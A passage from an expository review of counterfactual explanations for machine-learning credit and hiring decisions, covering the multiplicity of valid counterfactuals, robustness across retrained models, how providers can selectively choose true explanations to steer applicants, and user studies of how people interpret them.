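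A provider with several algorithms can still almost always find a true explanation that omits any given feature. By the result about hitting sets, a feature appears in every valid counterfactual only if its actual value alone guarantees the decision, and few models depend that heavily on one feature. The ten algorithms also return only a few of the valid counterfactuals, so the true share of features that a provider could omit is at least as high as the measured share.

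Brughmans and colleagues report that a provider can also choose an explanation that includes a feature it wants to mention. That feature may not need to change for the decision to be reversed. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, compare the same ten algorithms on one refused credit applicant from Australia. Every feature appears in at least one explanation, but four of the 14, including sex, change only in the output of an algorithm called WIT. WIT returns the closest record in the data that got the other decision, and this record differs from the applicant's in all 14 features. DiCE and another algorithm, SEDC, each reverse the same decision by changing a single feature. WIT's counterfactual is valid, but it gives the recipient no good reason to conclude that sex mattered.

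The algorithms produce different counterfactuals partly because they are designed for different goals, such as small changes, few changes or realistic results. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) makes the same point about earlier comparisons. But different goals can't fully explain the differences, because the four algorithms designed only for closeness already leave out 97% of features between them. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) observes that even very similar methods produce significantly different counterfactuals, and that no single method is best. As the law-school example showed, rescaling the features is enough to change the counterfactual.

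### Ranking the explanations

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, treat a long list of explanations as a practical matter of choosing criteria to rank them by, rather than as a defect. In their example, a system flags a credit card payment made abroad, at a casino, by someone who doesn't usually gamble. The system would not have flagged the payment if it had been made at home, or if it had been for something the cardholder often buys. Both explanations are correct, but the company might lead with the location because that is easier to communicate.

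Before ranking the explanations, they also reduce their number by removing the evidence a feature provides, rather than considering every value it could have. For instance, they replace the foreign location with the cardholder's home country. An explanation is then a set of features where replacing all of them in this way changes the decision, but replacing only some of them does not.

Suppose the typical applicant at the invented bank earns £46,000, has been in the job for five years, owes £7,000 and doesn't live in a favoured postcode. Giving the refused applicant these values one at a time adds six points for income, four for years in the job, five for debt and none for postcode. Income and years together add ten points, and income and debt add eleven, both enough for approval. Years and debt add only nine, which is too few. She therefore has two explanations instead of 37 counterfactuals,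 and both include income. This method gives an explanation for everyone the bank refuses, because the bank approves the typical applicant, who scores 49. But the explanations depend on what counts as typical. If the typical income were £51,000, income alone would be enough, and no explanation would include years or debt.

Having several explanations can help the recipient. Brughmans and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant whose only counterfactual is to change her sex or have less education. She can't act on that, but a longer list gives her a better chance of finding a change she can make. They take from Bordt and colleagues the distinction between cooperative situations, such as a doctor and a patient who both want the patient to recover, and adversarial ones, such as a bank and an applicant it has refused. Goethals and colleagues also say that having many explanations is "not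 necessarily a bad thing" when everyone has the same goal, as when data scientists look for errors in their own company's model. Ranking explanations by relevance works well in cooperative situations, but in adversarial ones it lets the provider decide what is relevant.

### Equally good models

The bank might replace its model with another from the same Rashomon set, the group of models that fit the data almost equally well.

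Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, define the Rashomon set as follows:

R(ε) = {θ : L(θ) ≤ L(θ̂) + ε}

Here θ is all of a model's weights, and L(θ) is its average error on the training data plus a small penalty for large weights. The best model has weights θ̂, and ε is the extra error someone will tolerate. The set contains every model whose error is within ε of the best.

Some researchers use a relative tolerance. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) trained 85 models of six kinds on each of two data sets and kept those whose error was within 15% of the lowest. This left 16 models for California house prices, all of one kind, and 27 models of two kinds for red wine quality. Both numbers depend on the tolerance and on which models they chose to train. When they used an explanation method called LIME, all 27 wine models had the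 same most important feature. With SHAP, another explanation method, about 12% of the pairs of wine models disagreed about which feature was most important. These methods produce importance scores rather than counterfactuals, but the results show that models with nearly equal accuracy can disagree, though they don't have to.

Counterfactuals can disagree even when the decisions agree. Take the invented bank's other formula, the equally accurate one without the postcode term. Suppose it adds income and three times the years in the job, subtracts twice the debt, and approves anyone who scores 40 or more. The refused applicant scores 40 + 9 − 24 = 25, so the second formula turns her down as well. This is how her four single changes do under it:

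| Change | Score under second formula | Approved? |
|---|---|---|
| Income of £50,000 | 35 | no |
| Eight years in the job | 40 | yes |
| Debt of £2,000 | 45 | yes |
| Favoured postcode | 25 | no |

Of the 37 counterfactuals for the first formula, 21 are also valid for the second. In these, the number of extra years plus the number of thousands of pounds of debt repaid is at least five. If she can change only her income, she needs £55,000 to satisfy both formulas, £5,000 more than the first requires.

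A counterfactual that fails under a new model is still a true explanation of the old decision, so it remains just as useful to an applicant who wants to contest the refusal. But an applicant who spends two years raising her income to the figure the bank gave her may be refused again.

### What retraining does

The nearest counterfactual is especially fragile because it lies on or just past the decision boundary. If retraining moves the boundary slightly the wrong way, the counterfactual is no longer valid. Pawelczyk and colleagues studied this problem in 2020 for linear models and random forests. According to Jiang, Rago and colleagues (2025) in *Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity*, Pawelczyk and colleagues mainly found that counterfactuals that resemble real records are more likely than the nearest ones to hold across equally good models. They also linked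 validity to distance, so that a counterfactual further from the original case would be less likely to fail.

*Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* (Black, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2021) tested both ideas on neural networks with six data sets, three of them about credit. For each data set, the researchers trained a network and used several existing methods to compute counterfactuals for cases it had not trained on. They then trained 100 more networks with the same settings but different random starting weights, and another 100 with one training record left out each time. The failure rate is the average share of these later networks that give a counterfactual a different decision than the first network did.

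Leaving out a single record was enough to do damage. It made 36% of the nearest counterfactuals fail for German credit records, 55% for American home equity loans and 27% for Taiwanese credit records. New starting weights were usually worse. The highest rate was 94%, on records of epileptic seizures. The table gives the failure rates with new starting weights for the three credit data sets, with the average Euclidean distance from the original case in brackets:

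| Data | Nearest counterfactual | Pawelczyk and colleagues' method | Nearest, then Stable Neighbor Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 56% (4.49) | 35% (7.15) | 6% (6.23) |
| US home equity loans | 61% (0.11) | 15% (1.35) | 0% (1.71) |
| Taiwanese credit | 72% (2.65) | 20% (4.24) | 4% (4.68) |

The method of Pawelczyk and colleagues searches among inputs that resemble the data, which clearly reduces failures but requires larger changes. Distance alone is a poor predictor of failure. On the Taiwanese data, another method gave counterfactuals at an average distance of 0.75, and 24% of them failed, compared with 72% of those at 2.65. Across the six data sets, differences in distance accounted for between 1% and 17% of the variation in failure rates.

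Black and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the decision boundary. A linear model has one flat boundary, so moving an input further past it makes the input safer. A neural network's boundary has many pieces, and an input that moves away from one can come close to another. They prove that this can happen even in a network with a single hidden layer.

Their alternative, Stable Neighbor Search, takes an existing counterfactual and looks nearby for an input where the network is confident and its output changes only slowly. Because measuring this directly would take too much computation, they place ten points along the straight line from an all-zero input to each nearby candidate, add up the network's scores for the new decision at these points, and choose the candidate with the highest total. The table shows that this nearly eliminates failures, but the home equity counterfactuals end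 up more than fifteen times as far away as the nearest ones. Black and colleagues conclude that a stable counterfactual usually has to be further away than the minimum, though distance alone doesn't make it stable.

Their experiments test milder changes than those at a real bank, which may also change the kind of model, the settings or the data it collects. They say they did not cover such changes.

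### Counterfactuals for a whole Rashomon set

Stable Neighbor Search relies on a rule of thumb. Turbal and colleagues wanted a guarantee, so their method, ElliCE, looks for the nearest input that every model in the Rashomon set would approve. The set usually contains infinitely many models, since the weights can vary by tiny amounts, and its exact shape is too hard to compute. ElliCE replaces it with an ellipsoid, which is a stretched sphere, centred on the weights of the best model:

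½ (θ − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ − θ̂) ≤ ε

The matrix H describes how quickly the error grows as the weights move away from the best ones. If the data determine a weight precisely, changing it raises the error steeply, so the ellipsoid is narrow in that direction. The ellipsoid is long in directions where the data leave the weights uncertain.

For a linear model, the score of an input x is its values multiplied by the weights and added up. Turbal and colleagues prove that the lowest score any model in the ellipsoid gives to x is

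θ̂ᵀx − √(2ε xᵀH⁻¹x)

The first term is the best model's score, and the second is a deduction for uncertainty about the weights. An input is valid for all the models if its score still reaches the threshold after the deduction. ElliCE finds the closest input, by Euclidean distance, that meets this condition.

In a small example with invented numbers, a model has two inputs, each with a best weight of 1, and approves at a score of 2.5. Let ε be 0.02, and let H have the entries 1 and 1/16 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first weight can then lie between 0.8 and 1.2, and the second between 0.2 and 1.8. The best model gives a score of 4 to both the input (3, 1) and the input (1, 3). After the deduction, the first input scores 3.0 and the second 1.6. Only the first is a counterfactual that holds for every model, because it relies mainly on the weight that the data determine well.

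Turbal and colleagues prove that as ε increases and the counterfactual has to hold for more models, the distance to it increases too, as it did when the refused applicant needed £55,000 instead of £50,000. They also prove that ElliCE gives only one answer for a given person and ε, and say that this resolves the problem of multiple explanations, at least for Euclidean distance. But the nearest Euclidean counterfactual of an ordinary linear model is also unique, and a provider who switches to Manhattan distance or freezes an input will still get a different one.

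To test ElliCE, Turbal and colleagues could not check every model in the Rashomon set, so they generated good models in three ways. They retrained with new starting weights, added random noise to the weights of a trained network, and altered its weights deliberately. A counterfactual passed only if every model in the group gave it the wanted decision. These are the results for neural networks on credit data from the American company FICO, where each method had to return a record from the data. The distances are in brackets:

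| Method | Retrained networks | Random noise | Deliberate changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElliCE | 100% (3.53) | 100% (4.91) | 100% (5.06) |
| Delta-robustness | 100% (4.00) | 100% (5.67) | 96% (5.70) |
| T:Rex | 83% (3.12) | 1% (3.07) | 0% (2.77) |

Delta-robustness requires a counterfactual to survive any change in the network's weights up to a fixed size. T:Rex scores a counterfactual's stability by how much the network's output varies around it. The gap between the methods is smaller on the German credit data, where all three passed at least 97% of the time at similar distances. On the diabetes records, when the methods could construct new inputs, ElliCE passed 98% or 99% of the time. ROAR, another method, passed 86% of the time with retrained networks but only 31% with deliberate changes, though its counterfactuals were closer to the original inputs than ElliCE's.

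ElliCE is also fast, because the formula replaces a search through models. On the FICO data it took 1.8 seconds, compared with 7.0 for T:Rex and 242 for delta-robustness. It can also hold chosen inputs fixed. One of its first suggestions for a German applicant involved changing the applicant's age. When Turbal and colleagues ruled this out, ElliCE proposed a smaller loan over a shorter period.

The guarantee covers only the ellipsoid, which approximates the Rashomon set. For a neural network, ElliCE varies only the weights of the last layer, so a fully retrained network may fall outside the guarantee, although the tests with retrained networks went well. The Rashomon set also depends on the training data. If the bank adds three years of new borrowers, the best model changes and so does the set around it.

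### Letting several models decide together

A bank can also keep several good models and use all of them for each decision, usually by majority vote. Jiang and colleagues imagine an unemployed 33-year-old with a low credit rating who applies for a loan. Two of the bank's three models reject the application, so the bank rejects it. It is less clear which counterfactual the bank should give. One that works for the first model may fail for the second, and one that works for both may be harder to achieve.

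One proposed method chooses the outcome and the counterfactual together, using computational argumentation, a branch of computer science that deals with conflicting claims. It treats each model and each model's counterfactual as an argument. Two models attack each other if they give the person different decisions, and a counterfactual and a model attack each other if the counterfactual isn't valid for that model. A model and its own counterfactual support each other. An argument also attacks whatever is attacked by an argument it supports, so if the first model's counterfactual attacks the second model, the first model does too. The method looks for groups of arguments that don't conflict with each other and can counter every attack from outside the group.

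The result can differ from a majority vote. Suppose three models reject an applicant and two approve her, but each rejecting model's counterfactual fails under the other two. These conflicts mean that no two rejecting models can be in the same group. If the approving models agree on their counterfactuals, they form a group of four arguments (two models and their counterfactuals), while each rejecting model has a group of two. If the bank follows the largest group, the applicant gets the loan. This may look odd, since most of the models rejected her. One defense is that the three rejecting models gave the same verdict but disagreed on what would have changed it.

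Jiang and colleagues prove that simple extensions of majority voting lack some of the properties they consider desirable when recourse matters. They tested eight versions of their method on three data sets and report that it had these properties and respected users' preferences among the models, such as a preference for fairer ones, without making the predictions worse. For each applicant, the bank has to run every model and compute a counterfactual for each one. The chosen counterfactual is also only as reliable as the collection of models, and it may fail under a model that the bank trains later.

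When there are several models, "you would have got the loan" is incomplete because it doesn't say which models would have approved it. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Multiplicity and Their Use in Computational Argumentation* therefore defines a counterfactual relative to a specified group of models that would have to decide differently. One of the two formulas would approve the refused applicant at £50,000, and both would approve her at £55,000.

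## How the choice of counterfactual steers the recipient

Suppose the invented bank keeps its first formula and never makes a false statement to an applicant. It still has to decide which of the refused applicant's many valid counterfactuals to give her. If it tells her an income of £50,000 would have been enough, she may look for better pay. If it tells her a debt of £2,000 would have been enough, she may pay down her debt. If it tells her about the postcode, she may complain. The bank can consider these reactions before it chooses.

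### Getting a different true answer

Goethals and colleagues describe how a provider can get the explanation it wants without changing the model or its data. It can switch to another kind of explanation, such as a chart of feature importance. They expect people to notice if the provider switches from one applicant to the next, because the results look so different.

A less conspicuous method is to keep giving counterfactuals but change the algorithm that generates them. For the refused Australian applicant from the last section, five of the algorithms give these results. The values are coded, so they are not plain years or dollars:

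| Algorithm | Changes that reverse the refusal |
|---|---|
| DiCE | Other investments from 0 to 24 |
| SEDC | Bank account from 0 to 1 |
| CBR | Bank account from 0 to 1, time at address from 22 to 0.25 |
| NICE, version for few changes | Time at address, job status, time in employment, savings |
| NICE, version for plausible results | Age, time at address, home status, occupation, time in employment, housing expense, savings |

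DiCE's explanation would lead the person to conclude that investments matter, and SEDC's that a bank account does. A lender would have a reason to prefer the first if it sells investments and the second if it wants new account holders. CBR's counterfactual is also valid, but it includes a shorter time at the same address. Someone who gets it may believe that moving house would help, although SEDC's result shows that the bank account alone is enough.

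The provider can also keep the algorithm and change its settings. DiCE lets its user list the features that may change. If the provider takes race and sex off the list, DiCE will never return a counterfactual that reveals discrimination, however much the model relies on those features. Providers also freeze features to give sensible advice about the next application, so the setting alone doesn't prove bad intentions.

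Some algorithms give different answers each time they run, and others return several answers at once. Goethals and colleagues point out that a provider can rerun the first kind until it likes the result, or pick from the list that the second kind returns. Suppose the invented bank's algorithm returns one of the refused applicant's four single changes at random, and the bank shows her only the result of the last run. If the bank wants her to pay off debt, it will need four runs on average to get that answer, and it has a 94% chance of getting it at least once in ten runs.

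### Motives and discretion

A provider may want to avoid liability by making an unfair model look fair, which is called *fairwashing*. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that needs no false statement. A lender tells a woman that she would have got the loan if she had had an income above $3,000, spent ten more years in her job and asked for $100,000 less. It deliberately doesn't tell her that she would also have got it if she had been a man. Because the three shortfalls are large, she is likely to believe that she was far from qualifying.

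Other providers want to promote their beliefs. Goethals and colleagues imagine an organisation that favours strict immigration rules and has a model that predicts how well immigrants will integrate. The model uses language skills, employment and government support, but the organisation's explanations leave out government support. Readers may then mistake this selective account of the model for an account of what affects integration.

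A provider can also discourage applicants it doesn't want. Suppose two people with identical records apply to the invented bank and both fall ten points short. The bank tells the one it likes to pay off £10,000 of debt, which he can do from his savings, and tells the other that she needs five more years in her job. The model gave both the same score, so an auditor who tests only its decisions will find nothing wrong.

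The choice of counterfactual can also have a financial motive. *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* proposes a platform that places advertisements next to explanations and calls the idea a double-edged sword. Goethals and colleagues illustrate it with a rejected job applicant who learns that knowing Python would have got him an interview, and sees an advertisement for a Python course beside the explanation. The course may be just what he needs, but the platform earns more from some true explanations than from others, and he can't tell whether that affected the one he got.

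Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that when an explanation mentions only some features, whoever decides what to leave out gains a new power over the applicant. This is so even though the law may require the explanation in order to give applicants some power over the decision. In their example, lenders decide how much to charge as well as whether to lend, so "you would have got the loan" is incomplete without an interest rate.

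Suppose the invented bank lends at 9% to applicants who score 44 or more and at 5% to those who score 54 or more. The refused applicant would have got a loan at 9% with an income of £50,000 and at 5% with £60,000. On a loan of £10,000, the difference in interest is about £400 in the first year. If the bank mentions only the £50,000, she may never learn of the 5% rate. A provider could ask her which rate she wants, choose the one it thinks is best for her, or choose the one that earns it the most.

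Even a well-meaning bank would struggle to choose for her. Barocas and colleagues point out that the bank doesn't know whether she is ill, has a baby or plans to go back to college, all of which affect which change is easiest for her. It could find out by collecting more data about her, but protecting her autonomy this way would invade her privacy.

One reply is that somebody has to select what to explain, because a person who sees the whole model may find it overwhelming and prefer a short explanation from someone who understands it. Barocas and colleagues take this seriously and compare it to hiring a lawyer. The client hands over private information and some decisions, yet hardly anyone thinks that she has lost her autonomy. But a lawyer, unlike a lender, has a legal duty to act in her interest. American credit law forbids lenders to leave out a principal reason for a refusal, but it doesn't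 clearly define "principal".

The bank also has a legitimate reason to keep explanations short, because each one reveals part of the model. From the counterfactuals about income, years and debt, anyone could work out that a year in the job counts as much as £2,000 more income or £2,000 less debt. Barocas and colleagues therefore expect firms to resist giving applicants long lists or tools for trying out changes, even though these would do the most to limit the firms' discretion.

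### What one counterfactual reveals about the others

How much an explanation misleads the applicant depends on how she thinks the bank selected it. Suppose she knows that the model uses her income, years in the job and debt, and that changing any one of them could have got her the loan. She thinks there is a 50% chance that the model also uses her postcode, in which case a favoured postcode would have been enough too. The bank then tells her that she would have got the loan with an income of £50,000.

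Let a be the chance that she would get this explanation if the model uses postcode, and b the chance if it doesn't. Because she starts at 50%, Bayes' rule gives her new probability that the model uses postcode as

a / (a + b)

If she thinks the bank draws one of the single-change counterfactuals at random, a is 1/4, because there are four to draw from, and b is 1/3. The result is 3/7, or 43%. Other assumptions give other results:

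| How she thinks the bank chooses | a | b | Probability that postcode counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all single changes | 1/4 | 1/3 | 43% |
| At random, but never postcode | 1/3 | 1/3 | 50% |
| Postcode whenever it counts, otherwise at random | 0 | 1/3 | 0% |

The explanation is the same in every row, and it is true. The model does use her postcode, so a perfect explanation would have raised her confidence in that to 100%. If the bank always hides postcode, her confidence should stay at 50%, because she would have heard about one of the other features whether or not the model used her postcode. If she wrongly assumes that the bank would have named postcode if the model used it, she becomes certain that the model doesn't use it.

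More explanations can mislead the applicant further. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that her postcode mattered, and the bank gives her three counterfactuals, about income, years and debt. If the postcode mattered, there were four counterfactuals to choose from, and a random choice of three would leave out the postcode one time in four. If it didn't matter, these three were the only ones the bank could give. So if she assumes the bank chose at random, her probability that the postcode mattered falls to 0.25 / (0.25 + 1), or 20%. But if the bank always hides the postcode, three explanations contain no more evidence about it than one, and her probability should stay at 50%.

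The diverse sets that Wachter and colleagues recommended are more informative only if the provider doesn't filter them. If the provider picked three of the four counterfactuals at random, the postcode would appear 75% of the time, and she would then know that the model uses it. If the provider does filter, a longer list looks more complete and misleads her more.

Some suspicion protects her, but only partly. If she thinks the bank is equally likely to draw at random or to hide the postcode, her probability that the postcode matters is 47% after one explanation about income and 38% after all three. This assumes that she has thought of the postcode. Barocas and colleagues note that applicants may not know which features a model uses, and someone who has never considered her postcode has no probability to revise. Experiments would be needed to show whether real people reason in anything like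 this way.

### Disclosure and persuasion

Economists have studied similar choices in models of disclosure, where an informed party can stay silent but can't lie. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that silence may not help a seller who has something to hide. Sellers of the best goods prove their quality, so buyers expect less of everyone who stays silent. The best of the remaining sellers then want to prove their quality too, and so on, until buyers treat silence as an admission of poor quality.

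A bank can hide its use of postcodes because a valid counterfactual can only prove that a feature counts. A bank that ignores postcodes would need a different kind of statement to prove it, such as "you would have been refused in a favoured postcode too". If all such banks made these statements, hiding the postcode would be pointless, because silence would raise the applicant's probability that her bank uses postcodes to 100%. But as long as applicants don't expect such statements, a bank that makes none doesn't reveal whether it uses postcodes.

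In models of persuasion, the informed party commits in advance to a rule for what it will communicate, and the recipient knows the rule. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced the best-known version, Bayesian persuasion. *Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse* (Harris et al., 2021) applies it to a lender that wants to keep its model secret. The lender announces its rule before it trains the model, then recommends an action to each applicant. She revises her beliefs and does whatever now seems best for her, so the rule works only if she expects the recommended action to be at least as good for her as any other.

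Suppose a loan is worth £2,000 to an applicant, and paying off her debt early would cost her £1,000 in fees. She thinks there is a 30% chance that doing so would get her the loan. The expected benefit is £600, so without advice she keeps her debt. The bank would like her to pay it off whether or not that would get her the loan. If the bank recommended early repayment only when it would work, she would repay early 30% of the time.

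The bank can do better by announcing that it will always recommend paying off the debt when that would work, and three times out of seven when it wouldn't. She then gets the recommendation 60% of the time, and half of those recommendations are right. Her expected benefit from following it is £1,000, which just covers the fees, so we can suppose that she follows it, which doubles how often she pays off the debt.

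Harris and colleagues prove that, compared with giving no advice, the best such rule leaves neither side worse off on average and can leave the lender much better off. In the example, the applicant gains nothing on average. If the bank had revealed its model, she would have paid only when paying worked and gained £300 on average. So the applicant can still do worse under the rule than she would with full disclosure.

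Finding the best rule can require an exponentially large calculation, so Harris and colleagues also give a faster method that finds a nearly optimal rule. In simulations based partly on real home equity loan data, the best rule served the lender considerably better than revealing everything or nothing.

The bank in the persuasion example recommends changes that it knows won't work, but it publishes its rule for choosing them and sticks to it. An ordinary provider of counterfactuals has to give valid ones, but it can choose among them in secret after seeing the applicant's file. Publishing the rule protects the recipient, because if she knows how the bank chooses, her beliefs are right on average. With random draws, for instance, she would hear about the postcode one time in eight and be certain, and otherwise she would be at 43%, which averages out at 50%. If she doesn't know the rule, a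 set of entirely true statements can move her from 50% to 20% every time.

### Opposed interests

The earlier distinction between cooperative and adversarial situations comes from Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. They argue that most requests for an explanation arise in adversarial situations, where the recipient may use the explanation against the provider. They conclude that after-the-fact explanations of opaque models are of very limited use in these situations, and may do harm by making an unjustified decision look objective.

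They argue that an explanation has to be correct, whether people want it to trust a decision, contest it or do better next time. But a complicated model has no single true reason for its decision. On the German credit data, which has 20 features, a common type of opaque model had more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. Since there is no principled way to choose among them, a judge can't tell the bank that it gave the wrong one. An examiner who can submit inputs to the model to check whether the explanation is valid might as well ignore the explanation and test the model for discrimination directly.

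This last point is convincing for an examiner, but a refused applicant usually has no such access. For her, a counterfactual about her income is better than nothing, because it may lead her to a mistake in her records. The argument that there is no true reason is also weaker for counterfactuals than for methods that score the importance of each feature, since a valid counterfactual is true whether or not it is the only one. The remaining objection, that the provider chooses which counterfactual to give, is still serious.

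Bordt and colleagues also consider whether dealing with people repeatedly would keep a provider honest. A provider who expects to give many explanations loses trust if one turns out to be wrong, while one who gives a single explanation risks less. Repeated dealings discourage false counterfactuals, since an applicant who raises her income to £50,000 and is still refused will complain. They do much less to discourage selective ones, because an applicant who follows a true explanation doesn't learn about the others.

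However, applicants could compare their explanations. If a favoured postcode would have been enough for each of 20 refused applicants, and the bank picked one of the four single changes at random for each of them, the chance that none would be told about the postcode is about 0.3%. But a bank could also leave out postcodes without meaning to hide them. When changes are measured in standard deviations, as in the earlier table of distances, the postcode change is the furthest of the four, so a bank that always reported the nearest change would never mention it.

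*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* defines cherry-picking as choosing among the explanations that the provider's stated procedure allows, using a utility function that expresses what the provider wants. In experiments, cherry-picked explanations were statistically indistinguishable from ordinary ones in how close, plausible and sparse they were, and honest choices already varied on these measures by more than cherry-picking changed them. Reputation offers little protection, because even an auditor who knows the whole procedure may fail to detect the practice.

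### Explanation hacking

In *Explanation Hacking*, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) call this practice explanation hacking, which means choosing, among true explanations, the one that serves the provider's interest. The name is an analogy with p-hacking, in which a researcher tries one analysis after another until a result is statistically significant. A provider that reruns an algorithm until it likes the answer is doing something very similar. Unlike a p-hacked finding, which may well be false, a hacked counterfactual is still valid.

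Sullivan and Kasirzadeh criticize the demand that explanations be feasible and actionable. This demand is meant to help the recipient, but it can also give a provider a respectable reason to leave out whatever would embarrass it. The invented bank can say that it doesn't mention postcodes because most people can't simply move. Advice about what to change also implies that the applicant is the one who should change, which is misleading if the decision was wrong. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh propose that the provider instead give the explanation that best helps the recipient understand why the model decided as it did.

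One could argue that steering is often harmless or even good. If the bank's explanations lead people to pay off expensive debts, the applicants may benefit as much as the bank. Goethals and colleagues add that a provider may steer for the public good, for instance by avoiding explanations that reinforce a stereotype. But they doubt that an unregulated company should decide this.

Huang and Grote make the stronger objection that understanding a decision isn't enough for someone who wants to contest it. They imagine an applicant called Kenji, whom a company would have hired if he had one more year of experience. It would also have hired him if he were white. Experience may be the smallest change and even the main reason for the decision, but he should still be able to contest it because of the second counterfactual. They would allow this whenever the decision-maker has no right to use a feature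 and the model depends on it robustly enough to justify a review.

The refused applicant is in a similar position. In the earlier comparison, postcode accounted for none of the gap between her score and the typical applicant's, so an honest account of why she scored lower would leave it out. But the ten points for a favoured postcode would have got her the loan, and if the people in those postcodes are mostly white, she might have a discrimination claim.

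Giving her every counterfactual that could support a complaint isn't easy either. Huang and Grote describe a model that rejects a candidate and would still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but would accept her if she were a white man. To rule out discrimination, someone has to check each feature and each combination. With three yes-or-no features there are seven combinations to check, and with ten there are 1,023. Even a provider with nothing to hide will give her only a few of these, so she can't tell whether it left out the others to save time or to protect itself.

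## What people conclude from a counterfactual

When a bank tells a refused applicant that £50,000 would have been enough, what the applicant should conclude depends on how the bank chose that answer. Only experiments can show whether people reason this way, or whether they even take the statement to be about the bank's model, and few such experiments exist. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which 36 of 127 papers on counterfactuals included any test with users, and only 7% compared one algorithm with another.

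Researchers measure understanding by asking participants how satisfied they are with an explanation or how well they think they understand it, or by having them predict what the model will do with a new case. The two measures often give different results. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which counterfactuals made people more satisfied and trusting, but did not help them predict the model better than simpler explanations did. In another, by Wang and Yin, people predicted the model better but did not reliably trust it more or feel more confident.

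### Predicting the model

Some early results were encouraging. Lim and colleagues (2009) gave separate groups different kinds of explanation, and every group did better than people who got none, although those who got counterfactual answers to "why not?" did no better than those who got other kinds. Warren and colleagues (2022) used a simulated app that gives advice on drink-driving, and participants understood its predictions better with counterfactuals than with causal explanations or no explanation.

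A larger recent experiment is less encouraging. For *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) recruited 236 people online and showed them houses from a Dutch dataset, each with ten features. They randomly assigned participants to get no explanation, importance scores from SHAP, an ordinary counterfactual or an interval counterfactual. An ordinary counterfactual gives a single value for each feature, such as an income of £50,000, while an interval counterfactual gives a range, such as £50,000 to £60,000. In the study, both kinds described what would have to change for the model to price the house €50,000 lower.

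Participants did three tasks in the same order, with 20, 20 and 30 houses:

| Task | Ordinary counterfactual, compared with no explanation | Interval counterfactual, compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the true price after seeing the AI's prediction | Error 0.12 standard deviations smaller, not significant | Error 0.16 standard deviations smaller, significant |
| Estimate what the AI will predict, from the features alone | No significant difference | No significant difference |
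| Choose whether the AI or oneself should estimate the price | No significant difference | Chose the AI significantly more often |

The second task directly tested whether people could predict the model, and no explanation helped. Röber and colleagues also count the first task as a measure of understanding, but participants could see the AI's prediction while they did it. Because that prediction was fairly accurate, anyone who moved their estimate closer to it would have scored better without understanding the model. In the second task, everyone saw the AI's prediction after each guess, so the group without explanations could also learn from experience, which may have hidden a small benefit of the explanations.

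Röber and colleagues overstate their results when they describe interval counterfactuals as clearly superior. Intervals did better than no explanation, but the different kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from each other, and 0.16 is not much more than 0.12. In the third task, intervals raised the estimated odds that a given participant would choose the AI more than 50-fold, but this effect disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features. Relying on the AI was a good choice here, since participants tended to make larger errors on their own. The researchers never varied the model's accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether intervals would also lead people to rely on a bad model.

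### One counterfactual or several

In *Designing and evaluating explanation user interfaces for complex Machine Learning systems*, Bove (2023) tested whether showing people more counterfactuals helps. She recruited 112 people in Paris who knew little about AI or finance, and analysed the answers of 109. They read about a freelance graphic designer whose loan application a model had turned down. One group saw a single counterfactual, a second saw several, and a third saw several with aids for comparing them.

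Participants then judged whether statements about the explanation were right, for example that a loan 10 months shorter would have changed the model's prediction. On the seven questions that applied to all three groups, people with one counterfactual got 4.16 right on average, those with several got 5.14, and those with several and the comparison aids got 5.0. The first two groups differed by about 0.7 standard deviations, a sizeable effect. On the full set of 14 questions, which only the two groups with several counterfactuals could answer, the comparison aids made no difference (9.66 against 9.78).

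Satisfaction averaged 2.1 with one counterfactual, 2.5 with several and 2.9 with several plus the comparison aids. All three averages were below the middle of the scale, and only the difference between 2.1 and 2.9 was significant. The abstract of the published version, *Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users*, says that several counterfactuals improve satisfaction as well as understanding. In the thesis, however, they improved satisfaction significantly only when people also got help comparing them.

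The questions mostly tested whether people had read the explanation correctly. None tested whether people could predict the model's decision about somebody else, so the higher scores don't show that they could. Bove's open questions show more about what people do with one counterfactual. When she asked which examples they would use to explain the refusal, 21 of the 35 people in the first group added reasons from their own beliefs. One of them thought Swann should also open a savings account and find a stable job. With several counterfactuals, 15 people added such reasons, and with the comparison aids 11 did.

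Seeing several counterfactuals can also help people get a better decision next time. In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025), participants acted as career counsellors for students whom a model had turned down for an internship. Each participant read the rejection letter and chose courses for the student to take before reapplying, aiming to get the student accepted in as few semesters as possible. How long the courses would take depended on the timetable, which the algorithms that made the decision and the explanation could not access.

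In the first of three experiments, some letters contained a counterfactual and others contained reason codes, which list the features that affected the decision most. Students were accepted about equally often with either. When the timetable made the counterfactual's recommendation slow to follow, participants who had read counterfactuals got their students accepted later than those who had read reason codes. In the third experiment, two counterfactuals led to more acceptances than reason codes did, but the students still got in later when the timetable was unfavourable. Most participants with counterfactuals concentrated on getting their students accepted at all, while those with reason codes more often considered speed as well.

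Participants liked reason codes least in all three experiments, even though they often did as well or better with them. A provider who chose explanations by recipients' preferences would have dropped one that often served them well. The result also supports the worry of Barocas and colleagues that a bank doesn't know enough about an applicant's life to decide which change she should make.

### From the model to the world

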